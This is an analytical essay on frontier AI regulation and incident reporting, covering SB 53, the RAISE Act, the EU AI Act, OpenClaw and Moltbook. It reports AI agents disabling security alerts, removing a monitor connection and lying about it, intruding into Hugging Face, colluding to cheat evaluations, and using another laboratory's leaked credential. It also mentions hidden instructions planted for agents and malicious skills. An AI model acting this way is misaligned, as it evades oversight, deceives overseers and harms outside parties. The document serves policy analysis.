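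Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard after nine days. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Both organisations were slow, but Services Australia could not have started responding sooner without OpenAI's records or discovering the breach itself. Australia plans an AI safety regulator in response, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

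In October, two agents weakened the monitoring meant to catch such behaviour. While working on a repair, one disabled automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search of chat history as a reason to suppress the alerts. The other, while moving a program to a new system, removed the program's connection to the monitor so that the result would match an example, then falsely told the user that it had not. According to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. More careful instructions might have helped, but a better protection would be to deny coding agents permission to change a monitor at all, which only OpenAI could do.

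One company therefore held the model, the agents and the records in all three cases, so they are poor examples of dispersed causes. Many agents contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion, but one company could have stopped them all. The cases also count against the use premise, because no customer was involved. A defender could fairly reply that OpenAI was the user of its own models, but a duty on users would then fall on the same frontier developer.

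The causes were more spread out in a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. While trying to get into a simulated network, the model used a credential that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible, and it registered accounts with outside service providers. OpenAI reports that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet, and that the institute considers this a possible contributing cause. The institute could have written clearer instructions, the other laboratory could have protected its credential, and OpenAI could have trained the model not to use other people's credentials. Two of these three organisations are AI laboratories, so a regulator of AI developers would still have overseen some of the organisations that could have acted differently.

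### Why 19 is not a rate

OpenAI chose which incidents to publish and how to describe them. It spoke publicly about what it called the "wiki incident" only after Reuters had reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents.

The outside inquiry was also limited. OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues give a slightly longer official period, starting on 26 June, but almost all their data came from that week. The origins of the behaviour in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems were out of scope, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators had six days on site and more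 than a thousand very long transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, to read most of the material. They found no sign that it lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed. They say OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts and unusually generous access, so the limits don't suggest a cover-up.

Anyone who wanted the true number of incidents would need to know how many the company missed or kept private. If d is the share of incidents that it detects and s the share of those that it publishes, then

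true number = published number ÷ (d × s).

If OpenAI detected half of its incidents and published half of those, its 19 reports would represent 76 incidents. If it detected a tenth and published them all, they would represent 190. Nobody outside the company knows what share it detects or publishes, but the share it detects may be low. OpenAI did not discover or disclose most of the 19 incidents until months after they happened, and it recorded the Medicare breach only after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". In the hospital data case, an automated grader marked some of the model's responses as correct. In another case, on 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

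The count also can't show that OpenAI's agents behave worse than its competitors', because a company that searches its records and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Incident reports are also biased against the ecosystem view. OpenAI could reconstruct these incidents because it had stored its agents' actions and reasoning. If a start-up's agent and an insurer's agent misled each other about a patient, each company might have half of the record and neither might realise that anything had gone wrong. Incidents with dispersed causes are therefore less likely to be reported, and their absence from reports is weak evidence that they are rare.

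### OpenClaw

OpenClaw resembles Mueller's picture of AI as a collection of software, data and networks that nobody runs as a whole. Its code is open, its users choose the models, and strangers write many of its parts. As *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) explains, a user sends the agent a message through an app such as WhatsApp. OpenClaw then sends a language model the chat history, the agent's skills and the tools it may use. The agent can then run programs on the user's computer.

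A skill is a small program with written instructions for using it. Anyone can upload one to a marketplace called ClawHub, where the second most downloaded skill lets agents find and install other skills by themselves (*VeriGrey*, 2026).

Some of OpenClaw's failures had nothing to do with the model. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker take full control of someone's agent, and run any program on that person's computer, once the person clicked a malicious link. The attacker took over the software around the model, so a better model would not have helped, and testing the model before release could not have revealed the problem. OpenClaw's developers had to fix the flaw, and users then had to install the fix. This strongly supports the system premise.

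Several parties can help prevent harm from bad skills. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites a finding by the network equipment maker Cisco that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills, or roughly 8,000, had at least one vulnerability. A vulnerability is only an opening for an attacker, and many of these skills may never have caused harm. A skill's author can write it more carefully, the marketplace can check it, and the user can decline to install it. The model's developer can train the model to ignore malicious instructions in the text it reads. The marketplace is probably best placed to act, since one check there protects everyone who downloads the skill. But *VeriGrey* points out that existing scanners assess single skills and not the agent that combines them.

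OpenClaw is also a problem for the use premise, because many users can't do what the premise would require of them. The guide for non-technical users, such as students and office workers, covers risks such as management ports left open to attackers and programs that run with more privileges than they need. A hospital has technical staff who can correct such settings, but a student who wants help with email does not. Safer default settings from OpenClaw's developers would protect more people than a legal duty on each user. They might also protect people who have never heard of OpenClaw, since companies often copy or adapt influential open-source agents for their own products.

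### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 27 January 2026. It works like the discussion site Reddit, but agents write the posts, comment and vote. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) followed it until 6 October and found that it grew explosively for a few weeks, then slowly declined. Every agent in the data ran on OpenClaw, and a significant fraction of the registered accounts were inactive or not autonomous.

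*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses timing to estimate how many agents acted on their own. An agent left to itself tends to return to the site on a regular schedule, while a person who steps in makes the gaps between its posts uneven. The unevenness is the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap.

An agent that posts every four hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0 for the gaps between its posts. An agent with gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours also averages four hours, but its CoV is about 1.1, which suggests that a person was involved. By this method, only 9.2% of Moltbook's agents were clearly acting alone at the site's early peak of activity, before it shut down, compared with 47.9% in the burst after it restarted.

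Timing is an imperfect clue to whether an agent is acting on its own, because a person can schedule posts evenly and an agent that reacts to events will post unevenly. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that public traces alone can't show how much of the activity came from human prompting. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs and manner, so even a fully autonomous post may reflect the wishes of the agent's owner.

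The agents also interacted less than the site's appearance suggested. An autonomous agent that received a comment almost never commented on the other agent's posts in return, and was 23 times less likely to do so than people on human social networks. This fits Lee and colleagues' judgement that no valid society of agents exists yet.

Much of what went wrong on Moltbook supports the use premise. People bypassed the site's checks on who was an agent, then posted spam in bulk and planted hidden instructions for other agents to follow. Some of them could be punished under laws against fraud or computer misuse, and the site's operator could have made the checks harder to bypass. Model developers also played a part, because an agent whose model has weak safeguards will carry out its owner's harmful instructions on a large scale.

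Moltbook was also easier to control than one might expect of a network with thousands of agents and many owners. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that every agent follows instructions in files that the platform supplies, including a file of rules. The operator could in principle change how every agent behaved by editing one of these files. After a security breach, the operator shut the site and disconnected every agent by resetting the keys they used to log in. Their owners then had to notice and reconnect them, and three quarters of the agents first classed as autonomous never reappeared in the study's later data.

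### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Some failures can occur only when there is more than one agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts them by what the agents are trying to do. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but get in one another's way. In conflict, their goals differ, and they end up worse off than if they had compromised. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete or work separately.

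Agents in the Hugging Face incident sometimes coordinated badly. Some sent automatic updates so often that they blocked other agents' work, and they ignored requests to pause. In early July, agents had also been so active that they brought down the package store they were using to exchange messages. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages. An evaluator who watched only one agent use the store would have seen nothing likely to overload it.

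Conflict is harder to illustrate with today's agents. In the same incident, a few agents took destructive action to stop the others from transferring private data, but that conflict protected outsiders. Automated trading provides an older and more harmful example. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators later found that high-speed traders had passed futures contracts back and forth, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Each firm's program was designed to limit that firm's losses. Those programs were far simpler than a language model, but the same thing could happen among trading agents that had each passed every test alone.

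The July agents also helped one another cheat, although OpenAI wanted them to work separately so that it could measure what each could do. A test of a single agent would have missed this. However, nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so testing many copies together might have caught it. A developer can run a thousand copies together before release and see whether they start to cooperate against instructions. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

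When the agents belong to different companies, no developer can run such a test on the actual market. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations that had apparently begun to set prices with software. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. Economists would expect this result if the programs had learned not to undercut each other, though it doesn't prove that they colluded. Neither station's records would have revealed the pattern. The researchers could see it because, since 2013, German law has required petrol stations to report every price change to the competition authority.

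## What frontier AI laws attach their duties to

The German reporting rule binds petrol stations, whatever software they use to set their prices. The main frontier AI laws similarly place their duties on companies, although they use a property of a model to decide whom they cover. Many of those duties concern how a company behaves rather than what one model can do. The assumption behind the argument that frontier oversight is obsolete, that AI laws regulate individual models, is therefore only partly true.

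### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California in 2024, and it became the test case for model-based regulation in the United States. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have had to submit plans for testing the models and reducing the risk of mass casualties or very costly damage. If a developer failed to take reasonable care and such a disaster followed, the state's attorney general could have sought damages.

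Critics focused on the trigger. Their most common objection, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recount, was that computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a threshold that only the leading companies crossed in 2024 would later catch many smaller ones. Legislators responded by adding a second condition, that the computing power used for training must cost at least $100 million. Together, the two conditions work like a threshold that rises as prices fall. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million one year and half as much two years later, a developer would then have to use 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

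Critics also pointed out that no research had found that models become especially dangerous at 10^26 operations. Most supporters defended the number only as a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4. That defence is reasonable, because laws often use rough substitutes for what legislators care about, such as a minimum driving age for maturity. But its strength depends on how well the number of operations tracks the danger.

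Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether the AI was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

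Newsom's two objections imply different changes to the law. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the law should cover more developers, and if the danger depends on the setting, it should regulate the use of AI in settings such as hospitals and banks, as the use premise implies. Neither objection depends on intelligence being collective, and neither is a reason to exempt frontier developers.

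OpenAI had provided evidence for the first objection earlier that month, when it released the first version of o1 and a much smaller model, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly below the bill's threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

### The laws that followed

Newsom had experts write a report on frontier AI policy that strongly emphasized transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report gave Wiener the go-ahead for a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the new law made California the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

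The table compares California's SB 53 with three other instruments. The California details come from the statute's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The New York details come from the law firm Davis Polk's analysis (2026) of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who has the duties | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
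| California, SB 53 | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The model's developer | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same two thresholds | Developers that build, deploy or operate such models in New York | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours and register with the state | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
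| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | A general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities", presumed above 10^25 operations | The developer that offers the model in the EU | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | A model's result on a classified test of cyber capability | Developers that volunteer | Give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners | In force |

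SB 53's heaviest duties depend on both the model and the company. They apply to a "large frontier developer", which has trained or begun training a model above the compute threshold and has enough revenue, counting companies under common control. Its framework must explain how it assesses dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased weights and manages risks from internal use of its models. Every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that internal use. The law protects staff who assess or manage such risks if they report serious dangers.

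These rules would cover a developer that ran a million agents in its own data centres and never sold anything built on them, if its revenue was high enough. Connecting a frontier model to somebody else's tools doesn't put the results outside SB 53, because the law excludes harm that a model causes together with other software only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm".

A more serious gap is in the definition of an incident. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report either the Hugging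 Face intrusion or the Medicare breach. Regulating systems or companies instead of models would not close this gap unless legislators also changed the definition.

The penalties are also small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on computing power in 2025, or about $1 million every 33 minutes. Brookings presents SB 53 as a first step that provides transparency and builds evidence for later regulation.

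New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. The act originally used computing power to identify the large developers with the heaviest duties, but the final version uses revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

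New York's registration duty attaches to the company more than to any particular model. A large developer must disclose its owners to the Department of Financial Services, update that information every two years or when it changes, and pay a share of the cost of administering the Act. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to overseeing companies.

Legislators in both states also justified these duties in terms that sound like the distributed intelligence framing. In both SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, they wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". They treat safety as something many parties produce together, and conclude that frontier developers, as one of those parties, need legal duties.

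Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the law's requirement that developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The audits begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard, since frontier developers will operate in all three states.

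### Europe's lower threshold

The EU AI Act comes closer to regulating individual models, because its main duties on systemic risk require developers to test and assess each model that qualifies. Its compute threshold is a tenth of California's, but a model that crosses it is only presumed to pose a systemic risk. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that the model doesn't pose one. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. The Act regulates high-risk uses separately, so it doesn't rely only on checks of the model.

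Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California requires developers to publish their reports, while the EU Act requires disclosure directly to regulators. Reports sent only to a regulator can include trade secrets that a company would remove from a public document, but a hospital choosing a model can't read them.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show how much the choice of threshold matters.

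| Model | Operations used in training | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the states' 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

If these estimates are roughly right, GPT-5 would not count as a frontier model in California or New York, although it was one of the most capable models in the world when OpenAI released it. OpenAI could still be a frontier developer because of some other model, but its framework and its reports on new models would not have to cover GPT-5. The Commission could designate Kimi K2.5 if the evidence justified it, but California has no such power.

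California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models that are behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature would have to pass any changes.

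### A classified threshold

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) selects models by their cyber capabilities, regardless of how much computing power their training took. The order directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of these capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". A small model could therefore qualify if it is very good at hacking. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but couldn't break into a network.

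The order expressly rules out using this programme as authority for compulsory licences. It is less certain that the programme is voluntary in practice, since the administration effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market in the same month. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

Secrecy makes the programme hard to assess. The White House finalised the details in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). They were still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner wrote that it was unclear which models the programme covered. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the government could widen or narrow the programme's scope without public notice.

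The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It therefore uses both review of models and punishment for misuse, rather than either alone.

### Congress and the states

Congress could override the state laws through federal pre-emption. The president can't repeal a state statute by executive order, but his administration can challenge one in court. A December 2025 order called for action, including possible lawsuits, against the "most onerous and excessive" state AI laws. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law applies to how companies use AI in decisions about people, so regulating use does not protect a state from federal opposition.

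The White House wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, Biometric Update reports. They could therefore still regulate much of how AI is used, but the reason for this split is the division of power between states and the federal government, not where intelligence is located.

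Three proposals from 2026 would combine pre-emption, or a single national standard, with federal duties for developers:

- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years while leaving laws on its use alone, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
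- In July, they and other members introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarises it).
- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

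The Senate draft would revive the duty of care that Newsom's veto blocked in California. The Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Congress had passed none of the three by early December 2026. Any that it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

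### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of the system premise and still want to regulate frontier developers. They start with o1, which improves at many tasks when it does more computation before answering. The same model can therefore be more or less capable depending on how much computation its user devotes to each answer, and training compute doesn't measure this.

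Training compute is also becoming harder to measure. Developers used to devote about 99% of it to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025, industry observers thought later stages took 10 to 20%. SB 53 counts this later training, but a regulator would still have to decide whether to count the computing power that another model used to write training examples, or that went into a long experiment that failed to improve the model. If states decided differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another. Developers would also have a reason to choose a counting method that kept them just below the threshold.

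A law could instead apply to models that have dangerous properties, such as a strong tendency to deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for those properties. They also want regulation to help people discover dangers early, which it can't do if it applies only after someone has shown that a model is dangerous.

Combinations of models are another difficulty. A developer might run hundreds of small models in parallel, each below the threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that this is safer than running one large model. A developer might also own a highly capable agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the two could be dangerous together.

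Some dangers don't come from a model's properties. A foreign government could steal an unpublished training method and use it to build its own models. A badly vetted employee could sabotage the systems a developer relies on for safety. A developer could quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent such failures.

Each of these examples involves a company that owns the models, decides how to combine them, keeps the secrets and hires the staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore move from the model to a larger unit, as the distributed intelligence framing recommends, and choose the frontier developer. A supporter of the unit step would need to explain why the unit should be the customer's system rather than the organisation that built most of its capability.

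They compare AI developers with banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight by mismanaging its business, so regulators supervise the whole bank. The comparison fits a developer that runs its models on its own servers and can change them at any time. An open-weight model is more like the drug, except that anyone can alter it after its release.

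Their illustrative trigger covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Counting planned spending allows duties to begin before a large training run does. California's revenue test would miss a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had nothing to sell, unless it had an affiliate with enough revenue.

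Their approach would also change what developers report. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one, and lets large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it was training, storing or deploying. Between those reports, it would also report major decisions, such as building an existing model into a much more powerful system. A developer could no longer avoid a report by calling a new model an update.

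### Texas and the cost of use-based rules

Their main example of a use-based rule is House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until mid-March 2025. It would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance, health care and similar opportunities. The bill would have covered developers, distributors and users of AI, except small businesses.

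The bill defined a decision so broadly that it included minor steps towards a final choice. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a business advertising a job on social media. An algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, so the business might have needed an impact assessment just to post it. They describe this business as small, although by their own account the bill exempted small businesses. The example works better for a medium-sized company, which would still have had to answer technical questions about an algorithm it didn't build.

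Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such rules to centralise decisions about AI within companies. If every use might need an assessment, senior managers will want to approve each one, and employees will have less freedom to find out what the technology is good for.

HB 1709 shows that a use-based law can burden far more people than a frontier law, but a use-based law does not have to be that broad. Texas later passed a much narrower AI law, and legislators could require a pharmacist to check AI-generated medication orders without regulating job advertisements. A better argument against relying only on use-based rules is that an AI system might harm its own user, for example through blackmail or fraud, and a legal duty on that user would not help much.

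### Below the billion-dollar line

A company might try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. Very few companies compete at the frontier, so an attempt to hide one would also be easy to notice.

Developers that really do spend less are a harder problem. OpenAI probably used about $8 billion of computing power for research and training in 2025, and training Kimi K2.5 took about one eleventh as much computation as training GPT-5. If the same ratio applied to a follower's whole research budget, it would spend about $730 million a year and fall below the trigger. This is a rough illustration, since total budgets needn't follow the ratio for a single model, but a strong follower could plausibly escape the rule.

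Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if models well behind the frontier can help many people make biological weapons. A second set of rules could work for slightly smaller companies if there were only a few such companies. If there were many, governments might consider restricting who can possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They admit they have no very good answer, though they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Since open models trail closed ones by perhaps 4 to 10 months, a government would not have long to build those protections after a dangerous capability appeared.

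Open-weight releases create another gap. Someone who downloads a large developer's model and removes its safeguards would be far below the $1 billion trigger. SB 53 would not cover that person either, because it counts as frontier developers only those who have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations.

Spending is also only a proxy for danger, since a company could spend $1 billion on mediocre models while a more efficient one built something dangerous for half as much. Accountants would have to separate research from ordinary business when the same chips run experiments and serve customers. The proposed definition also requires a technical judgement, because it covers only work aimed at abilities comparable to a typical person's. But legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than changes in training methods, and tax authorities already have experience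 deciding what counts as research.

### Which laws are out of date

The criticism that these laws are obsolete is most justified for compute thresholds. SB 1047 would have used one to decide which models it covered, and California and New York use one now. These laws can miss a small but capable model, a team of such models, or a model whose ability comes from long thinking. Europe's threshold is less vulnerable because the Commission can consider factors other than compute. The federal cyber test avoids the problem by measuring capability directly, though its results will depend on the tools and thinking time testers give each model.

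The charge is much weaker against what the laws require once they apply. New York's registration, Illinois's audits and California's rules on weight security, internal use and whistleblowers concern a company's conduct. They would still make sense if every AI product were a society of agents, as long as a company trained the models behind it. The charge is stronger against reports on individual new models, since a model can change a great deal when someone builds a system around it.

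A better trigger would therefore fix more than repeal would. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention combining model-based and company-based tests. California could, for example, keep its compute threshold and also cover every advanced model from a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The law would then cover GPT-5 because OpenAI spends that much. It would cover Kimi K2.5 only if Moonshot did too, and California would still need a way to make a company in Beijing comply.

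## Which safety duties would lose their holder

If lawmakers stopped regulating frontier developers, other people could perform some safety duties nearly as well, but nobody would be left to perform others. Whether someone else could take over a duty depends on who has the necessary knowledge, access to the model and its records, and the means to act on what they find.

### The problem of many hands

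The problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome, can make it seem unfair to give any one contributor a safety duty. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem among government officials in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge, or everyone together. Thompson thought both responses distort responsibility, and preferred to ask what each person had caused and whether they had acted freely and knowingly.

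In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers and added three barriers to accountability. People accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. Nissenbaum later helped extend the argument to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022).

One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programmers, managers and hospital staff all played some part. After an overdose at a Texas clinic, the manufacturer told the clinic's physicist that it knew of no others, although it had already investigated one in Canada. After a second overdose at the clinic, the physicist and the machine's operator worked out for themselves how to reproduce the fault. But they could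 not repair the software or find out what had happened at other hospitals.

Thompson returned to the problem in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), which answers the common excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If the excuse works for one person, it works for everyone, and then nobody is responsible. Frontier developers can use the dispersal premise to make the same excuse, arguing that a competitor will soon release a similar model. Thompson's answer addresses only blame. A government considering a compulsory delay still has to ask whether the delay would achieve anything.

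Thompson also concedes that, after a disaster, everyone's individual faults may add up to less than the harm. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that philosophers have been too quick to find such gaps in responsibility. Thompson proposes appointing overseers in advance to find and correct flaws in how an organisation works. This means "creating more hands", but with more precisely defined responsibilities. Overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which conflict because people learn most about an organisation by working closely with it.

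The law also often treats shared causation as a reason to add duties. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had fired towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose pellet had hit his eye. California's supreme court held each hunter liable unless he could prove the pellet wasn't his. Supply-chain law adds duties before any harm occurs. A 2013 US statute requires drug manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies each to investigate suspicious medicines, and a pharmacy can't skip this on the grounds that the wholesaler should have done it.

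Adding safety duties can make missed faults less likely or more likely. If one party misses a fault 20% of the time, three equally careful parties working independently will all miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if each relaxes because the others are also checking, and misses the fault 60% of the time, all three will miss it 21.6% of the time, which is worse than one careful check. Extra duties therefore help only if each party has a specific task and is accountable for it.

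### Eight duties under three regimes

The table below compares three regimes in their pure forms: use-based rules, which bind users and deployers; entity-based rules, which bind the largest developers; and ecosystem-wide governance, which binds the operators of agent networks and the owners of agents that join them, but doesn't regulate training. A duty is "lost" if nobody bound by the rules could perform it. The DeepMind proposal for agent markets would do better than pure ecosystem-wide governance because it also keeps safety checks on individual agents.

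| Duty | Who can perform it | Use-based rules | Ecosystem-wide governance | Entity-based rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | The developer, and outsiders it admits | Lost | Partly kept: certifiers can test agents as they join | Kept |
| Examining a model's tendencies during training | The developer, and outsiders it admits | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Securing weights and algorithmic secrets | The developer and its cloud provider | Lost | Partly kept: cloud companies can protect the machines | Kept |
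| Governing internal use before release | The developer | Lost, unless the developer counts as a user | Lost, unless the rules cover private networks | Kept |
| Monitoring and withdrawing a released model | Whoever hosts the model | Partly kept: each customer can switch off its own product | Kept for registered agents | Kept, except for open weights |
| Reporting incidents | Whoever holds the records | Partly kept: users report what they see | Partly kept: misses accidents inside a laboratory | Kept for developers, but not for small deployers |
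| Protecting staff who raise concerns | Employers, under a law that courts enforce | Partly kept | Partly kept | Kept for developers' staff |
| Paying for damage | Anyone with money or insurance | Kept, mainly for deployers | Kept, through deposits and insurance | Kept, but only for large companies |

Entity-based rules preserve the most duties, partly because developers can perform most of the eight duties on the list. A list of hospital safety duties would favour use-based rules. Several of the eight are also barely required by law today, so a use-based regime would often give up the chance to impose a duty rather than one already in force.

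### Duties before release

Several outside organisations have the expertise to test a model for dangerous capabilities, but before release only the developer can give them access to it. A hospital can check whether its medication assistant gets doses right, but it has neither the expertise nor any reason to check whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen.

Even expert outsiders depend on the developer. In its June pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It solved some that no public model had solved, so METR could not use the tasks to find the limit of the model's abilities. METR relied partly on information from Anthropic to judge that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Certifiers in an agent market could run similar tests, but only after the developer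 had released the model, and only on agents whose owners wanted to join.

Examining a model's tendencies during training requires even more access, because the evidence includes earlier versions of the model and the rewards that shaped it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several lapses that Anthropic described in its August 2026 report. In one, the company directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run. In another, it exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading. A model may then learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less informative to people who later check it for signs of trouble. A customer who receives only the finished model's answers can't discover any of this.

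Even without a legal duty, developers have a commercial reason to protect their weights and algorithmic secrets, but it is weaker than the public's reason. Suppose a security measure costs $100 million and makes a theft 2 percentage points less likely. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the measure saves the developer $20 million on average, so the developer won't buy it. If the thief would also do $10 billion of damage to everyone else, the measure saves $220 million on average in total, more than twice its price. A cloud company could protect the buildings and machines, but it doesn't vet the developer's staff or decide which of them may copy the weights.

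Use-based laws usually list activities such as lending, hiring and medical care, so they would usually not cover a developer that uses its own agents for AI research, though such a law could in principle treat the developer as a user. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors".

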